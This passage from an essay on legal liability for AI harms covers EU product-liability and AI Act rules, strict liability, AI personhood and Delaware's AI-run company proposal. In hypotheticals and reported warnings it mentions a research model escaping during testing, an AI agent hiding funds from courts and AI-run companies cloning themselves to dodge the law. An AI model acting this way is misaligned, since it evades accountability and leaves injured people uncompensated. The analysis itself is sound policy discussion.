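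The call company would count as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the system outside the integrator's control. Broadly, this means a change that increases the risk and that the integrator didn't foresee in its original risk assessment. Switching off night-time review probably wouldn't qualify if the integrator had offered that setting, but replacing the language model with a cheaper one might.

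When more than one company is liable under the directive, the woman can claim the full amount from any of them, and that company can then try to recover a share from the others. In a California negligence suit, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each owes only its own percentage of the damages for pain and suffering.

Suppose the woman's medical bills come to 60,000 and a court values her pain and suffering at 100,000, in euros or dollars. A California jury assigns 50% of the fault to the integrator, 30% to the call company and 20% to the model company, and the integrator goes bankrupt. She can still recover the full 60,000 for medical bills from the other two, but only 50,000 for pain and suffering. Under the directive, the model company alone could owe her the full 160,000 if its model was defective and national law compensates pain and suffering.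 If the model wasn't defective, she would have nobody solvent to sue under the directive and would have to prove a case against the call company under national law.

The directive also excludes many of the harms that AI systems cause. People, but not companies, can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Purely financial loss and discrimination don't qualify on their own, so the directive wouldn't help the residents recover their $6,000 or a European applicant in Derek Mobley's position. A manufacturer is also exempt if it never placed the product on the market, which would be a problem for victims of a research model that escapes during testing.

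### Evidence and presumptions

The woman has to prove her injury, the defect and the connection between them. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

The directive also tells courts when to presume that a product was defective:

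- The company fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or causal connection is likely can also benefit from a presumption of it. Companies can rebut all of these presumptions.

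In the woman's case, the transcript and the summary might be enough evidence. A lawyer could compare them to show that the system left out the most important words, without explaining why the neural network did so. American judges can sometimes draw similar conclusions without a special rule. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of an autonomous car that runs a red light, where a court might infer fault from the event itself. Lior thinks that AI labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying their models may deserve a share.

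The presumptions don't apply to the woman's claim against the call company, which depends on national rules about fault. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with such claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

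### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies before anyone gets hurt, but it doesn't itself provide for compensation. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system in its professional activities.

Under the AI Act, the integrator is therefore the provider of the emergency-call system, and the call company is its deployer. Reed and colleagues find these terms unhelpful because the Act has no separate word for a company that adapts someone else's model. They call such a company the deployer and its customer the user. "Deployer" then means the integrator in their paper but the call company in the Act, so anyone drafting a contract should define the term.

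The AI Act treats evaluating and classifying emergency calls as a high-risk use. The integrator would have to manage the system's risks, build in logging, write instructions and make human oversight possible. The call company would have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the instructions required someone to review routine calls at night, switching off that review would breach the call company's duty to follow them. The model company has different duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. Since August 2025, these have included giving integrators documentation about the model's capabilities and limits.

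Article 25 deals with companies that change roles. A distributor, deployer or other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of these things:

- puts its own name or trademark on the system
- substantially modifies it, and it remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk

Suppose the integrator had sold its product as a tool for summarising complaints to shops, and the call company had decided to use it for emergencies. The call company would then replace the integrator as the provider of that particular system, but the integrator would still have to cooperate and supply information and reasonable technical access. The integrator would not have this duty if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system.

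Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. The integrator might have learned from such an agreement that the model tends to leave out bad news, which could otherwise lie beyond the integrator's accountability horizon.

These high-risk duties, including Article 25, don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency calls, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay also weakens the Product Liability Directive for about a year, because claimants can't use a breach of the AI Act's high-risk requirements to establish a presumption of defect until they apply.

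### Paying without finding the decisive choice

Liability without proof of fault is called strict liability. If the woman sues the integrator under the directive, the court has to decide whether the system was safe enough and whether the defect injured her, but not whether the model, the ten-word limit or the missing review was the decisive failure. The integrator can owe her the full amount even if the other companies behaved worse.

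That helps her considerably. If even the best tracing tools find the right step in only about a quarter of long runs, compensation shouldn't depend on finding it. It is also reasonable to put the cost on the company that chose the components, sold the result and could have insured against accidents.

Strict liability also helps when nobody was careless. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for claims if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk from AI agents. Suppose the emergency system handles a million calls a year and, after every reasonable precaution, still dangerously misjudges one in 100,000. Ten people a year would be injured even though nobody was negligent. Under a general rule of strict liability, all ten would be compensated, and the price of the service would include the cost. The result is less certain under the directive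 because a court might decide that people aren't entitled to expect a lower error rate.

*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) supports a stricter approach. American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which carry serious risks even when people take reasonable care. If courts treated the testing of advanced AI the same way, a bystander could claim compensation without showing that the model was a defective product. But it would be hard to justify treating an AI that reads invoices like blasting, and courts would have to decide which models are dangerous enough for strict liability.

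Paying the woman leaves other people at risk if nobody finds out what went wrong. The integrator might raise the word limit to 30 and consider the problem solved, while the model company keeps selling 50 other integrators a model that omits bad news. The companies may later argue over who should pay, but they can settle privately. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan compares negligence with strict liability and discusses the significance of producing information and of reputational sanctions. A negligence trial can supply both, because the plaintiff has to show publicly what a company did wrong.

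Many negligence claims settle before trial, so removing the need to prove fault may lose less information about accidents than it seems. Uber settled with members of Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks, and the NTSB's separate investigation revealed the braking rules and the unwatched recordings. A country that makes AI companies pay without proof of fault could give a similar independent body the power to investigate serious accidents. Victims wouldn't have to wait for its findings to be compensated, and other companies could learn from them.

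Strict liability still requires a company that can pay. Blycha and colleagues add that the size of the risk could discourage companies from using AI agents at all unless they can manage and insure it. They also doubt that courts could use their existing methods to trace an agent's actions to the person who should be liable.

### An AI with no owner

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, but it keeps running and years later causes harm. The system may also be based on open-source code from contributors all over the world, so no single developer is an obvious defendant.

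One proposal is to make such a system a legal person for limited purposes. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society grants because it is useful, and can divide up. An AI could therefore own money and face sanctions without having the right to vote, and nobody would have to settle whether it was conscious.

Their precedent is maritime law. A ship can cause enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a series of companies, so a claimant can bring an action against the ship itself. The authorities arrest the ship, and if the owner doesn't appear and satisfy the claim, the court can have the ship or its cargo sold to pay the judgment. A court could similarly seize an AI's operating funds or "arrest" its core software. For this to work, the AI would need a stable identity, such as an entry in a register or a cryptographic address.

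The proposal's main attraction is that a victim could receive money the system had earned, instead of nothing. But a court can sometimes seize a thing without making it a legal person. When the owner dies, the system and its funds would normally pass to heirs or, if there are none, to the state. Getting hold of them is harder. Unlike a ship, which has to enter a port eventually, software can move to a server in another country. Its money may also be in a cryptocurrency wallet that only the software can open, and legal personhood wouldn't give the court the key.

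### Bryson's objections

Leibo and colleagues cite Joanna Bryson in support of treating personhood as a choice for society, but she thinks granting it to AI would be a bad choice.

One of Bryson's objections is that penalties can't deter a machine. Fines and prison deter people because people care about losing money, freedom and company. Nobody has to build an AI system that suffers from such losses, and an engineer who added something like that suffering could also remove it.

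The comparison with ships partly answers this. Arrest can't deter a ship either, but a court can still sell the ship to pay the claimant. An AI agent with a budget might avoid actions that risk a fine, as it would any other expense, but only because someone had given it a goal that made money matter. The same goal could lead it to hide its money from the court. Seizure can therefore compensate victims and stop a harmful system, but it is a poor substitute for deterring the people who build one.

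Bryson also objects that people would use an AI person as a shell company, leaving it with the liabilities while they kept the profits. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing $10 million of harm, and a $300,000 safeguard would remove the risk. A company liable for the harm would buy the safeguard, because it expects to lose $1 million without it. If only the agent is liable, and it has $50,000, the company's expected loss is $5,000, so it would save money by leaving the safeguard out.

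Ordinary companies with limited liability create a similar temptation, but they have human directors, who can face lawsuits or prison for what they do personally. Judges can sometimes hold the owners liable too, if those owners have abused the company's separate status. These checks would be much weaker if an AI system ran the company and the company's owners stayed hidden.

Leibo and colleagues mainly have in mind systems that have no owner or an owner nobody can identify. The second group is more troubling because people can choose to be hard to identify, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. If the agent's liability replaced the operator's, operators would have another reason to hide. Legislators could reduce this risk by adding the agent's liability to the operator's, so that a victim could seize the agent's money and still sue the operator if they were found later. Similarly, arresting a ship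 doesn't normally release its owner from a personal claim.

Delaware is considering a related idea, a new kind of entity called the Artificial Intelligence Company. In a supervised test, it would let an AI agent sign contracts, own property and be sued, according to Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reports that a big question remains about transparency. On 26 October, House Oversight Committee chairman James Comer asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

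Supervision answers part of Bryson's objection, because the state would at least know that the company existed. But an AI-run company, unlike a ship, could clone itself. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports two researchers' warning that such companies could escape accountability this way. A court might seize one copy's $50,000 while another copy carried on the same business under a different name. Delaware could require all copies to share one registration and one insurance policy, but it would have to find the copies first, and an insurer would want to know who was paying the premiums.
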